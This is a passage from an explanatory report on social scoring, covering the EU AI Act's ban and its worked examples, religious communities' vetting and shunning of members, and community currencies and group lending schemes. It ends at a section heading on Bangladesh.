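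The Commission interprets social behaviour and personal characteristics very broadly. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, health, address and type of car. These count whether the operator was told them, inferred them from other data or predicted them. Almost every indicator in Meritown's regulation or Bologna's plan would qualify.

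For the ban to apply, the score must lead to worse treatment, or be capable of leading to it, but it need not be the only cause. One organisation can produce the score and another can act on it. As an example of worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, the Commission describes a tax office that uses people's social habits and internet connections to choose whom to inspect. As an example of disproportionate treatment, it imagines a municipality that uses AI to score residents' trustworthiness, then withdraws public benefits from low scorers or puts them under surveillance for failings such as too little volunteering, late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day.

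### Four schemes under the test

All four of the schemes below record social behaviour over time, so the outcome depends on the other elements. The last three are invented.

| Scheme | AI system? | Is anyone treated worse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bologna's wallet, as announced | None mentioned | Arguably, people who miss the discounts | Probably outside the ban |
| Compulsory city tariff kept by clerks | No | Yes | Outside |
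| Landlord's software that predicts bad tenants from their social media | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Congregation's points on a spreadsheet | No | Depends what the points buy | Outside |

Bologna could have run its wallet by giving a fixed number of points for each bus journey or sorted bag of waste. The city's legal position would be less certain if it used an AI model to judge who "manages energy well", because that judgement would affect the score. The legal outcome would depend on whether a missed discount counts as unfavourable treatment.

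Suppose a city enrols every adult in a points scheme, deducts points for late library books and withdraws housing benefit from anyone who scores below 600. The city is breaking the law if an AI system produces the score, but Article 5(1)(c) does not apply if clerks calculate it from a published tariff, even though residents lose the same benefit. The clerks' scheme is almost the same as the one in the Commission's example of an imaginary municipality.

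The ban also covers private landlords. If a landlord buys software that uses applicants' social media posts to predict which of them will cause trouble, both the landlord and the software's supplier are responsible, because the posts come from a different context from the refusal of a flat. A prediction based on relevant records of unpaid rent would probably be lawful, by analogy with the financial credit scoring that the Commission allows. A landlord's handwritten notes on tenants fall outside the ban, however unfair they are.

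A congregation might give members points for visiting the sick and cooking for new parents. If the points bring only a thank-you in the newsletter, it is hard to argue that the church treats anyone worse, so the scheme would probably be outside the ban even if an AI system did the scoring. If the points decide who gets an interest-free loan, a spreadsheet that only adds them up would probably still be outside the ban, which applies only to AI systems. But the ban could apply if the treasurer asked a chatbot to read the pastor's notes and rank the applicants. European data protection law can apply to the congregation's records in either case.

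### Whether a missed reward counts

Bugani's defence assumes that people who don't get a discount are no worse off, which is true compared with last year's prices. But the Act bans "detrimental or unfavourable" treatment. According to the Commission, detrimental treatment involves some harm, whereas unfavourable treatment only means treating a person less well than others, for instance by selecting them for an extra inspection. It adds that the ban may cover awards and preferential treatment, such as employment support and priority for housing or resettlement, because these imply less favourable treatment of everyone else.

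Yet the Commission also allows a shopping platform to use AI scores to reward customers who buy a lot and return little. These customers can get quicker returns, or a refund without sending the goods back. The Commission considers these advantages justified and proportionate, and notes that other customers keep the standard returns process. The two positions are compatible if the test is how much a reward disadvantages other people. Housing is scarce, so giving one family priority makes another wait, while a faster refund barely affects other shoppers.

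However, a reward in an unrelated context may be banned even if it is proportionate, because the Act treats unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment as alternative conditions and requires only one. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) says that the 2021 draft likewise covered detrimental treatment in an unrelated context, even if the treatment was justifiable and proportionate.

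On this reading, a city using AI could reward bus journeys with cheaper bus tickets, but it might break the law by rewarding a clean parking record with cheaper theatre tickets. That seems harsh for a theatre ticket, and a court could avoid this by deciding that so small a difference isn't unfavourable treatment. The rule makes more sense for larger rewards, such as a discount on heating that a resident could not otherwise afford.

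### Too narrow, or too vague

The draft Act applied only to public authorities and those acting for them. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records that Smuha and other researchers wanted to extend it to private operators. The draft also covered only scores of "trustworthiness", which it didn't define, and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* pointed out that many scoring practices could fit that term. The final text covers private operators and doesn't use the term.

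The ban still covers only AI systems, whereas Chinese schemes such as Suining's and Meritown's relied on official records and staff reports. A European city could therefore copy most of what was objectionable in them without using AI. A reasonable defence of this limit is that AI lets an operator combine far more data about far more people than clerks could handle, and that other laws cover scoring done by clerks.

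Those other laws have sometimes worked. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. Vigorito notes that the court found a violation of the right to privacy even though a statute authorised the system. Denmark's government stopped the "Gladsaxe model", a system for identifying children at risk, after the public and academics protested and it emerged that authorities were collecting more data than they needed. Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional, according to the Commission.

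The EU's Court of Justice has also strengthened the rights of people who are scored. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other third party relies heavily on it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a later case, against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which the court held that people can demand a meaningful explanation of how an automated decision about them was reached. Sesame Credit's users had no such explanation and never learned its formula. But a rule preventing a landlord from using a score would help someone who urgently needs a flat more than a right to understand the score.

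The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, because whether two contexts are "unrelated" depends on the individual case, and the Commission's own examples are hard to reconcile. It says the ban may cover preferential treatment in resettlement, but doesn't affect systems that use refugees' behaviour in a camp to decide on resettlement or employment, because the behaviour is relevant and migration law provides safeguards. It is not obvious why obeying camp rules is relevant to someone's employment, and a city could argue with similar confidence that paying parking fines is relevant to a bus discount.

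National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing after that date, knew of no announced action under it, so the ban's unclear parts had not yet been tested. The Commission says that if an authority investigates, the supplier and the user of the system must show that it is legitimate, explain how it works and identify where the data came from. A tenant rejected by the software would therefore not have to establish these things alone.

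## How religious communities have vetted and disciplined members

Religious communities have judged people's conduct and attached consequences to it for centuries, though most never used points. They examined people before admitting them and expelled some later, and outside lenders sometimes treated membership as a credit reference.

### Baptism as a credit reference

The German sociologist Max Weber travelled through the United States in 1904 and described what he heard there in an essay, "The Protestant Sects and the Spirit of Capitalism". On a train through what is now Oklahoma, a salesman of undertakers' hardware told him that people could believe what they liked, but that he wouldn't trust a farmer or businessman with fifty cents if the man belonged to no church. A German-born doctor in Cincinnati told Weber that his first patient began the consultation by naming the Baptist church he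 belonged to. The doctor was puzzled until an American colleague explained that the patient meant he would pay the bill.

In North Carolina, Weber watched a Baptist congregation baptize new members in a pond. One of his relatives had predicted that a particular young man would be among them because he wanted to open a bank. The town had few Baptists, but the relative expected the new banker to win customers of all religions from the whole district.

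Weber explained this by distinguishing a church, which people are born into, from a sect, which admits only those whose conduct it has approved. Before admitting the banker, the Baptists would have asked about his life back to childhood, including whether he drank, played cards or paid his debts late. Afterwards he had to keep the respect of fellow members who saw him every week, and if the congregation expelled him, he lost his credit and his friends. If he moved, he could take a certificate from his old congregation to a new one and get credit among strangers. If he got into financial trouble through no fault of his own, the congregation might help to settle his debts.

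Weber thought that the congregation's examination of applicants mattered more to creditors than its help with members' debts, even though that help worked like a guarantee. A respectable sect would admit only people whose conduct left little doubt about them. The banker's baptism was therefore still a useful signal despite his obvious business motive, because the Baptists had checked how he behaved, and a man who wants depositors has good reason to go on behaving well.

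Weber saw American business credit as a remnant of the stronger influence churches once had over social standing. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), he described a time when a Christian's social position depended on admission to communion, which gave the clergy an influence that modern people could not picture. Lin Junyue reportedly assumed a similar role for churches in remarking that China has none to enforce morality.

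Weber's evidence is thin, however. He relied on a few conversations and some family gossip, and did not compare how often Baptists and other borrowers defaulted. Baptists may have repaid more reliably because the examination selected honest people, because members feared expulsion, or because people with steady incomes were more likely to join. Anyone designing a new scheme would need to know which explanation was right, even though a lender would not. If members repaid mainly because they feared expulsion, the scheme would need a harsh penalty to succeed.

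The arrangement protected privacy fairly well. A certificate showed the next town that a man was a member in good standing without listing his debts or his card games, so strangers learned much less about him than Suining's newspaper readers learned about their neighbours. But it treated people unequally. The salesman would not give fifty cents' credit to an honest farmer who belonged to no church, nor, presumably, to someone whose congregation he had never heard of.

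### How strict rules keep out free riders

Examining every applicant takes effort, and it is hard to distinguish the devout from those who mainly want free meals. Odd and burdensome rules can help separate them. In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) treated religion as a club good, which members produce together and enjoy more when others take part. In his model, which assumes no special religious motives, perfectly rational members can benefit from strange prohibitions, even ones that achieve nothing in themselves.

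In a hypothetical congregation of five devout and five casual members, the devout members each give 10 hours a month to childcare, cooking and visiting, and the casual members give none. Each hour lowers the giver's wellbeing by 1 point. Every member gains 3 points for each hour that the ten members give on average. The congregation then bans alcohol and Saturday sport. The ban lowers a devout member's wellbeing by 5 points and a casual member's by 30, because most of the casual member's friends are at the pub or the football ground.

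| | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 5 devout, 5 casual | 5 devout |
| Average hours given | 5 | 10 |
| Benefit to each member | 15 | 30 |
| Devout member's net gain | 15 − 10 = 5 | 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 |
| Casual member's net gain | 15 | 0, having left |

The devout members end up 10 points better off, even though the ban's only direct effect on them is a loss. A casual member who came back alone would lower the average to 8.3 hours, gain 25 points of benefit and lose 30 to the ban, so casual members do better to stay away. If the ban took more than 15 points from each devout member, it would be too strict, and they would be better off putting up with the free riders.

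In the example, the number of hours people give is fixed. In practice, a strict rule can lead members to give more, because someone who has given up football has Saturdays free. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone's view that strictness "increases commitment, raises levels of participation" and lets a group offer its members more. Other sociologists are less sure. Gerald Marwell titled his reply to a later Iannaccone article "We Still Don't Know if Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why". One difficulty is that a church may be able to impose strict rules only because its members are already committed.

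Under this model, a community lending circle whose members have all given up something to belong should contain few people who joined just to borrow, which bodes well for repayment. But such rules select people by how much they would have to give up, which is a poor measure of honesty. A nurse who works on the sabbath or a man with an unbelieving wife might repay loans reliably and still find the rules too demanding. The rules also make leaving harder, because a member who has gone ten years without outside friendships has few people to go back to.

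### The temple recommend

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, examines them repeatedly. Anyone can attend its Sunday services, but a member needs a "recommend", a card that lasts two years, to enter one of its temples. To get or renew it, a member has an interview with the local bishop or one of his counsellors, then another with a leader of the stake, a group of neighbouring congregations. These men are unpaid volunteers.

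Both interviewers ask the same set questions, about fifteen of them. The Church publishes the questions and tells interviewers not to add requirements of their own. They ask about belief in God and support for the Church's leaders, but also about several other areas of life:

- sexual conduct and behaviour towards family members;
- honesty;
- paying a full tithe, a tenth of one's income;
- avoiding alcohol, tobacco, coffee and tea;
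- paying what one owes to a former spouse or to children.

The recommend therefore covers almost as many parts of life as a city's multivariate score, but the result is a pass or a fail. Members can't offset one thing with another, as David did with his rubble and his reading, so generous tithing can't make up for an affair. The recommend has the same drawback as a blacklist, because a member who won't give up coffee is kept out of the temple just as an unrepentant adulterer is.

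Published questions limit how far a bishop can act on a personal dislike, which is more protection than people had from Yuyao's ten villagers. The second interview can correct a lenient bishop more easily than a harsh one, because both leaders have to approve. The interviews rely mostly on the member's own answers, so the Church needs no cameras or informers, but a confident liar may pass. The card does not prove to outsiders that its holder pays debts.

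Inside the temple, members make religious covenants, are baptized on behalf of the dead and marry in ceremonies that they believe join couples for eternity. Parents without a recommend cannot watch their child's temple wedding. The Church eased the effect of this rule in 2019, when it stopped making couples who held a civil wedding first wait a year for the temple ceremony. Before then, families in countries such as the United States often had to choose between delaying the temple ceremony and holding a wedding that some of the parents could not attend.

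Church employees can also lose their jobs if they do not qualify for a recommend. The Church dismissed Arthur Mayson, a building engineer, for this reason after he had worked for about 16 years at a Church-run gymnasium in Salt Lake City that was open to the public. In 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld the legal exemption that lets religious employers prefer members of their own faith, even for non-religious work at a non-profit organisation. In 2022 the Church began requiring newly hired members to hold a recommend.

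Mayson's case is plainly spillover, since a man's tithing and drinking have little to do with whether he can maintain a building. The rule can be defended, because a church may reasonably want staff who live by its teachings, and a judge is badly placed to decide which jobs are religious. But an employee who must pay a full tithe to qualify returns a tenth of his wages to his employer, and if he stops believing, he risks losing both his income and his place in the community.

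### Disfellowshipping among Jehovah's Witnesses

Jehovah's Witnesses, a movement that began in the United States in the 1870s, have about nine million members worldwide. Their expulsions, long known in English as disfellowshipping, are unusually well documented because of a dispute in Norway. The judgment of the Supreme Court of Norway (2026) describes the rules for expulsion in detail.

A person becomes a Jehovah's Witness at baptism, after studying the Bible and talking with the congregation's elders, who check that the candidate is mature enough and understands the obligations. Those baptised as minors are usually 15 to 18. Elders may expel a member who rejects the community's doctrine, or who repeatedly breaks its commandments and does not repent. The grounds include adultery, homosexual acts, blasphemy and idolatry. Under guidelines from 2024, elders should deal more gently with minors.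 Two elders first talk to the young person with the parents, and a formal committee follows only if the conduct continues without repentance.

Other Witnesses then stop associating with the expelled person, as they do with anyone who resigns. Relatives in the same household carry on with ordinary family life but no longer share religious activities. Relatives who live elsewhere are expected to limit contact to necessary family business, such as looking after a parent who falls ill. Former members may still attend meetings and can apply to return.

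The elders also enforce the shunning. A member who deliberately keeps seeing an expelled friend, despite repeated warnings, can face a committee too. If the expelled person is a relative, the response is usually milder, such as losing responsibilities in the congregation. This resembles joint punishment in China, in that a few people decide the case and many more apply the penalty. However, a Chinese debtor can get off the list by paying, while a Witness who has stopped believing can't sincerely meet the condition for coming back.

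### Norway's dispute over leaving

Norway pays religious communities roughly the same amount per member as it pays the Church of Norway. Under a 2020 act, the state can refuse grants or registration to a community that violates children's rights or seriously violates other people's rights and freedoms. Registration brings the right to conduct legal marriages and stronger protection for what people tell their clergy in confidence.

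In February 2021, Jehovah's Witnesses in Norway claimed a grant for 12,727 members. Soon afterwards, a former member wrote to the responsible ministry about expulsion and shunning, and the ministry asked the county governor in Oslo to look into it.

| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | County governor | Refused the 2021 grant, citing the right to leave and children's rights |
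| September 2022 | Ministry of Children and Families | Upheld the refusal, relying only on children's rights |
| December 2022 | County governor | Cancelled the registration |
| March 2024 | Oslo District Court | Ruled for the state |
| March 2025 | Borgarting Court of Appeal | Ruled for the Witnesses |
| April 2026 | Supreme Court | Ruled for the Witnesses |

The Witnesses briefly got their registration back while they waited for the first trial. According to *NORWAY*, a statement by the advocacy group Human Rights Without Frontiers, the district court suspended the cancellation on 30 December 2022 but lifted the suspension in April 2023. The case eventually covered five years of grants. Norway had registered 724 religious and belief communities under the new act in 2021, and the Witnesses were the only one to lose that status.

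The district court found that shunning violated children's rights but did not decide whether it violated adults' right to leave. The Borgarting Court of Appeal declared the decisions invalid in 2025. It had doubts about the treatment of minors but concluded that this treatment was neither psychological violence nor "negative social control", the Norwegian term for systematic pressure to make people live by a group's norms.

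All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the state had not proved a violation of children's rights. The evidence included only one expelled minor, a 17-year-old, with no details of the case. The leading opinion accepted that explaining intimate matters to elders in front of one's parents could be humiliating, and that shunning could seriously affect a vulnerable teenager. It left open whether individual cases could violate children's rights, and whether proof of more expulsions would change the assessment.

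The judges split three to two on whether the threat of shunning puts improper pressure on members to stay. The majority accepted that the threat creates clear psychological pressure, but found no direct threats or coercion. It noted that shunning comes from the community's doctrine and that people know about the practice before they join. Members who stay also have rights, including the right to choose their own company. If the state withdrew money until they met former members socially, it would be pressing them to act against their religion.

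The majority also considered what former members still have after leaving. Witness children go to ordinary schools, adults have ordinary jobs, and the roughly 12,000 members live scattered across the country, so most neighbours do not cut off someone who leaves. This matters for community credit because people who left would have much less to fall back on if their congregation also decided who could borrow, or employed many of its own members.

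The two dissenting judges reasoned that because believers give up many freedoms when they join, it was more important that they could regain those freedoms by leaving. The judges therefore gave little weight to the fact that members had known about the shunning in advance. They accepted that relatives may choose to break off contact, but objected that the community tells them to, can discipline those who refuse, and intends the loss to be felt. They quoted Witness texts stating that losing the company of family and friends may bring a person to their senses.

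The dissenters thought the pressure was clearly improper for minors, who can decide to leave a religious community in Norway from the age of 15. A teenager who resigns would still live with their parents but lose most shared family activities, and could expect much less contact after moving out. The dissenters reached the same conclusion about adults, though with considerable doubt. They regarded the loss of registration as a fairly mild response because the Witnesses could go on worshipping and running their congregations as before.

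The majority and the dissenters disagreed largely about proof. The majority noted that nobody had produced a systematic study showing that members stayed because of the shunning, and that most of the witnesses who described its effects had left. The dissenters thought a real risk was enough. The majority's caution is understandable when a state is penalising a single religion, but testimony from people who left is a poor guide to why others stay, because members who stay for fear of losing their parents are unlikely to say so in court.

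The ruling settled what the state may do about funding and registration under this act. The threshold for refusing either is high, according to the Supreme Court of Norway's summary, *Decisions to deny Jehovah’s Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026). The court did not find that leaving is easy. Similar disputes have continued since the judgment. *Etter årelang tvist med staten, kan Samfundet igjen bli fratatt statsstøtte* (2026), in the Norwegian Christian newspaper Dagen, reports that another congregation, Samfundet, lost its grant and won it back on appeal in 2025. In September 2026 the county governor was again asking whether Samfundet was breaking the act.

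### Notes taken on the doorstep

Religious communities also keep records on people who have never joined. Jehovah's Witnesses preaching from door to door in Finland wrote down the names and addresses of people they met, along with details of their beliefs and families, to help with the next visit. These people had not agreed to this and often did not know about it. Congregations also used some of the information to keep a list of households that wanted no more visits.

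The argument over these notes lasted more than twenty years. Finland's data protection ombudsman issued an opinion in 2000 that the preachers needed consent, according to Law & Religion UK's *Door-to-door evangelism and data protection* (2023). In 2013 the country's Data Protection Board prohibited the community from collecting the data unless it followed the ordinary legal rules. The Witnesses replied that these were informal personal notes, which the community neither required nor saw.

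Finland's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the EU court ruled that Jehovah's Witnesses' preaching notes were not purely private. European data protection law exempts personal and household activities, such as keeping an address book. The exemption doesn't cover preaching to strangers, even though freedom of religion protects that preaching.

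The law covers handwritten records only if they belong to a "filing system", a term the court interpreted broadly. The notes qualified if their structure let someone easily find the entry for a particular person, even if they were not on index cards or in a special list. Notes arranged by district, with names and addresses, could meet this test.

According to the court's press release, *A religious community, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, is a controller* (2018), the community could share legal responsibility with the individual preachers because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. This applied even if it had no access to the notes and had given no written instructions about them. The court left it to the Finnish judges to confirm the facts.

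After Finland's courts applied this ruling, the Witnesses went to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, and lost in May 2023. The court's *Judgment concerning Finland* (2023) reports that the Finnish authorities had correctly balanced the community's interests against people's rights over their information, and that consent had been necessary. Some notes were meant to help the people they described. Religion Clause's *European Court* (2023), a legal blog post, mentions records of deaf people, kept so that a preacher who knew sign language could call next time. But a preacher can ask for permission to record that someone is deaf.

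If a congregation's volunteers visit families and write down in their own notebooks who has stopped drinking and who is behind with the rent, data protection law would probably apply to the notes, provided the entries are easy to find by name. The congregation would probably share responsibility for them even if its treasurer never read them. The EU's ban on social scoring would not cover handwritten notes like these.

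The Finnish cases concerned strangers, and the law gives religious bodies more freedom to keep records on their own people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has since replaced the directive that the court interpreted, lets non-profit religious bodies keep sensitive records on members, former members and regular contacts without their explicit consent, with suitable safeguards. They need consent to pass those records to outsiders. A congregation in the EU that wanted to write to a bank about a member's habits, as a kind of modern baptismal certificate, would therefore need the member's consent.

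None of this covers what the elders remember but don't write down. A congregation worried about the law could keep no records and let three elders decide from memory who deserved a loan. The applicant would then have no file to inspect or correct.

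## Time banks, mutual credit and group lending

Civic groups that run their own credit usually keep records on their members. In a time bank or a mutual credit circle, members trade favours and goods without money and record the trades in a shared ledger. Groups are most tempted to treat the ledger as evidence of a member's character when they start dealing with strangers or outside lenders.

### A ledger of three people

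In a time bank, an hour of work earns one credit, whatever the work is. McGuirk's *Timebanking in New Zealand as a prefigurative strategy* describes members swapping gardening, lifts to the supermarket, pet care and language lessons. A mutual credit circle works similarly, but its members agree on prices, so an hour of dentistry can cost more than an hour of weeding. In both, a person who receives help owes the group, not the helper. Members create the credits by trading, so nobody has to deposit any first.

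Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara start a time bank in which nobody may owe more than 3 hours.

| Trade | Anna | Boris | Clara | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna gardens for Boris for 2 hours | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Boris repairs Clara's roof for 3 hours | +2 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| Clara drives Anna around for 1 hour | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

The balances always add up to zero, because every trade adds to one member's balance the same amount it subtracts from another's. The roof repair brought Clara to the limit, so she had to work before she could ask for more help. She now owes 2 hours, so she can receive one more hour.

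If Clara moves away without working off her debt, Anna and Boris still have a credit each, but nobody left in the group owes anything. Anna could spend hers on Boris, but he would then hold two credits and could spend them only on Anna, who owes him nothing. They can cancel the credits and accept the loss. A larger group could cover the two hours with a small levy on all its members. Because of the limit, no departing member can leave the others more than 3 hours short. Someone who leaves in credit gives up the hours the group owes her, which is a modest penalty for leaving.

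A large positive balance is also a problem. Community Forge's *The mutual credit society*, an essay by an advocate of these schemes, points out that debtors can earn only if creditors spend, so all members should aim to return to zero. This makes the balance a poor guide to character. A retired carpenter with 40 hours in credit may be generous, or may not want anything the others offer. A member at zero may have given and received 100 hours, or may not have traded for years. The ledger also omits the quality of the work and any unrecorded help members give to relatives and neighbours.

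Some groups set rules about contributing. BrisLETS, an exchange in Brisbane, asks new members to offer at least one thing, even if only "an extra pair of hands", and may hide the accounts of those who offer nothing. The rule is mild, but it could be awkward for someone too ill to work.

### CENTs and its planned reputation currency

Community Exchange North-West Tasmania, or CENTs, planned to go further and keep records of its members' reputations. The group began in 2011 with a grant from the state's training agency, which hoped that trading favours would give unemployed people useful skills. Robin Krabbe, a doctoral researcher and member of the group, described the plan in two papers, *Building systems trust while accounting for ambivalent trust* (2013) and *Building trust* (2015).

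Early on, CENTs found that two new traders had run up a large debt in another exchange and left without making a reasonable attempt to reduce it. It saw signs that they might do the same again, warned them and then removed them. CENTs also set a debt limit, and it locks the accounts of members who exceed it without approval, so they can earn units but not spend them. These measures stay close to the ledger's purpose, because the group was using a record of unpaid trading debts to decide whom to trade with.

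The wider network that CENTs joined can impose a much heavier penalty. Community Exchange Systems' *Terms of Charter for Participating Exchanges* requires each local exchange to limit both debts and credits. If the network cancels an exchange's charter, its registrar may bar any member who abused the system from all the other exchanges. The network had 218 exchanges in 28 countries in 2010, so this amounts to an international blacklist, although people on it could still use ordinary money.

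CENTs planned to set its rules first, then recruit members, then encourage them to give feedback on trades, and from 2016 work towards a "reputation currency". Small "affinity groups" would meet regularly and update a record for each member. Krabbe suggested four criteria: the number of trades, their quality, the quality of the member's communication, and general adherence to norms the group had chosen. The last criterion could cover almost anything, so groups would be using the ledger to judge members as people, as well as their trading.

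Krabbe also hoped that unemployed members could use written feedback as a job reference, and thought that encouragement and "an element of compulsion" might help bring in jobseekers through the agencies that support their job search and check their eligibility for benefits. Both ideas are well meant, but together they could mean that a jobseeker has to join to keep her benefits and that employers then read what her neighbours wrote about her.

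Krabbe expected people who value their privacy to dislike the affinity groups, and argued that workplaces also make people cooperate with others they did not choose. But an employee is paid to cooperate, and her colleagues don't normally decide whether she can get her roof repaired.

There is no public sign that CENTs ever introduced the reputation currency. Krabbe's *Community currencies, sustainable wellbeing and the new socioeconomy in a postnormal world*, a short abstract for a 2016 conference, discusses CENTs without mentioning it. Tasmanian Times' *CENTs*, a later description of how members trade, doesn't mention it either. The scheme itself has survived, and Simbi's *Seeds* (2021), a listing on a trading website, has CENTs entries as late as May 2026. They include public reviews, mostly a line of thanks, and the titles "Top Circulator" and "Top Dealmaker". The titles may be monthly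 prizes for active traders, but they are very different from a group meeting to assess each member's conduct.

### Sarafu

Kenya's Sarafu is much larger and has published far more data about its users. It is run by Grassroots Economics, a non-profit foundation that issued its first paper vouchers in 2010, moved to mobile phones in 2016 and began using a blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers, in 2018.

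Use of Sarafu grew quickly during the pandemic, when the Red Cross supported the scheme in poor districts of Nairobi and Mombasa. In *Circulation of a digital community currency*, Mattsson, Criscione and Takes (2022) counted 8,354 accounts in January 2020 and almost 55,000 by June 2021. In those 18 months, users made over 400,000 transactions worth 293.7 million Sarafu. *Modeling financial transactions via random walks on temporal networks* (2026) puts the total at about $2.8 million among around 24,000 reasonably active users. That is roughly $6.50 a month each, which could matter to a poor household but would rarely cover its needs. Monthly volumes rose to almost ten times their February 2020 level, then fell back towards it in the areas that had grown most.

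These figures come from records that the foundation published for researchers. It removed names and phone numbers and replaced exact locations with broader areas. The records still list each account's area, livelihood (one of 14 types), reported gender, registration date and transactions. Researchers have used them to reconstruct how much each user held over time, for all but four accounts. *Holding Periods* (2022) used the records to study how long people kept their money before spending it.

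Mattsson and colleagues also found groups in the records that the foundation had not labelled. These were clusters of people who traded mainly with one another, and some probably correspond to single villages. Savings groups, and in a few cases faith leaders, were at the centre of local trade. The average user was in a small cluster with about 250 others. The records list 14 livelihoods and two genders, which works out at about nine people per combination in a cluster of that size, and registration dates narrow the field further. A neighbour who knew when a local shopkeeper had joined might well be able to pick out her account and see when she ran out of money. Removing names therefore protects people less in a village than in a city, although the researchers were studying circulation and not trying to identify anyone.

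The foundation has also considered using the records to judge people. Grassroots Economics' *CIC* (2022), a report on the future of such currencies, lists credit scores that "can reduce lending risk" among the possible uses of the data. These scores might help a trader with no bank history to borrow, but they would also give her reason to worry about how every purchase looked to a lender. Some users probably joined only to buy food during the pandemic.

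Since 2023, Sarafu has been a network in which groups and businesses issue their own vouchers for goods or services. Many users belong to a *chama*, a group of 10 to 30 people who pool resources and lend to one another. For *Affordances of Digital and Blockchain-based Community Currencies*, Evite (2025) spent two months with two of these groups on the Kenyan coast. Members take turns working on one another's farms and pay for the help in vouchers. In one group, each person had started with 400 vouchers, so a member with 500 knew that 100 of them were not really hers, and a member with 350 knew that others owed her 50.

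One member explained it to Evite that way, although this reverses the usual reading of a voucher, in which whoever holds more has a claim on the others.

 Either way, the aim is to get back to 400.

At the end of each round of work, the group settles up and holds a celebration called a Jubilee. Members with too many vouchers buy from the others, and those with too few bring goods to the next meeting. Sometimes the group clears a member's debt from its common fund. It can also suspend someone who repeatedly fails to turn up for others. Evite found that members who could not read sometimes said their PINs aloud so a neighbour could make a payment for them, which made theft easy.

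The number of people now using Sarafu is unclear. For July 2023 to July 2025, Grassroots Economics' *2025 Sarafu Network* (2025) gives 4,476 users and 251,449 exchanges, while its *Prospering economies built by thriving communities* gives 26,367 users and 285,197 exchanges. The two may define a user differently, but neither explains the gap. In the foundation's 2025 survey of 855 active users, 84 per cent said Sarafu had raised their income. The survey had no comparison group and left out people who had stopped using Sarafu, so it mainly shows that those who stayed were satisfied.

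### Why most of these schemes stay small

CENTs had 154 members by December 2013, in a region of about 110,000 people. *Trading for the good life*, in the Tasmanian newspaper *The Examiner*, later reported about 500 active members across the state. Krabbe cites an estimate that community currencies meet at most 5 per cent of their members' needs. Members can get eggs, massages and second-hand clothes, but they still need ordinary money for rent, fuel and taxes.

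Valuing every hour equally also puts off people who could earn much more elsewhere. An electrician who finds that an hour of rewiring earns her an hour of dog-walking may soon stop offering to rewire houses, which would give other members less reason to stay. Unemployed people, whom CENTs was meant to help, may lack the confidence to advertise their skills.

The need for trust also limits growth, because members lend to one another without security, which is easier when they know each other. Community Forge regards small groups as an advantage and proposes linking many of them. But members then have to trade with strangers again, and Krabbe proposed the reputation currency partly to solve that problem.

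### Neighbours who answer for one another's loans

Group lending has grown far larger than time banks or mutual credit, mainly because a bank or charity supplies ordinary money. Its best-known form comes from Grameen Bank, which the economist Muhammad Yunus started as a project in a Bangladeshi village in 1976. Five women who know each other form a group, and several groups meet every week with a bank worker. Originally, two members borrowed first, and the others had to wait until those two had shown they could keep up their payments. Each woman paid her instalment in front of the rest. If one stopped paying, the others could be refused another loan.

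Many lenders went further and made members pay a neighbour's missed instalments. The idea is that poor borrowers have no property to pledge, but their neighbours know who is reliable and can press them to pay. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showed in 1995 that this rule can help or hurt the lender. Suppose five women owe $100 each, and each values the chance to borrow again at $150. They all lose that chance unless the bank receives the full $500.

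| Members who cannot pay | Cost to each of the others | Bank receives with group liability | Bank receives with individual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $500 | $500 |
| 1 | $125 | $500 | $400 |
| 2 | $167 | $0 | $300 |

When one woman cannot pay, the other four cover her debt because each would rather pay $125 than lose the $150 she would forfeit by stopping. When two cannot pay, the remaining three would each have to pay $167, so they stop as well, although all three would have repaid their own loans. Now suppose that a woman who stops paying also loses her neighbours' goodwill, which she values at $30. She would rather pay $167 than lose $180, so the bank gets everything back. In this example, the lender therefore has a reason to want the women's fear of losing their neighbours' goodwill to be strong.

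### Whether group liability improves repayment

The best evidence suggests that lenders can often do without group liability. Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan ran two randomised trials with a bank in the Philippines and published the results in 2014. In the first, the bank removed group liability from some of 169 existing centres, chosen at random. Default did not rise over the next three years, and the converted centres attracted more clients. In the second, the bank randomly assigned new areas to group or individual liability. Default was about the same under both after two years, but loan officers set up fewer groups under individual liability, perhaps because they were more nervous about whom they lent to.

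Borrowers in both trials still met every week. They were no longer responsible for one another's debts, but everyone could still see who had failed to pay, so embarrassment may have kept them repaying. A trial in rural Mongolia, published by Orazio Attanasio and colleagues in 2015, makes this less likely. It compared group and individual loans, neither of which required public repayment meetings, and also found no difference in repayment.

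Fenella Carpena and colleagues, however, found that when one Indian lender switched from individual to group liability, the same borrowers missed fewer instalments. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the result, but it is a reason not to dismiss group liability altogether.

Meetings may also improve repayment by helping neighbours get to know each other, which may make them more willing to help someone through a bad month. Benjamin Feigenberg, Erica Field and Rohini Pande studied Indian borrowers who were responsible only for their own loans, and randomly assigned them to meet weekly or monthly. Those who had met weekly saw more of each other long afterwards, were more willing to share risks and were about a third as likely to default on their next loan.

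### Shame and seizure in Bangladesh

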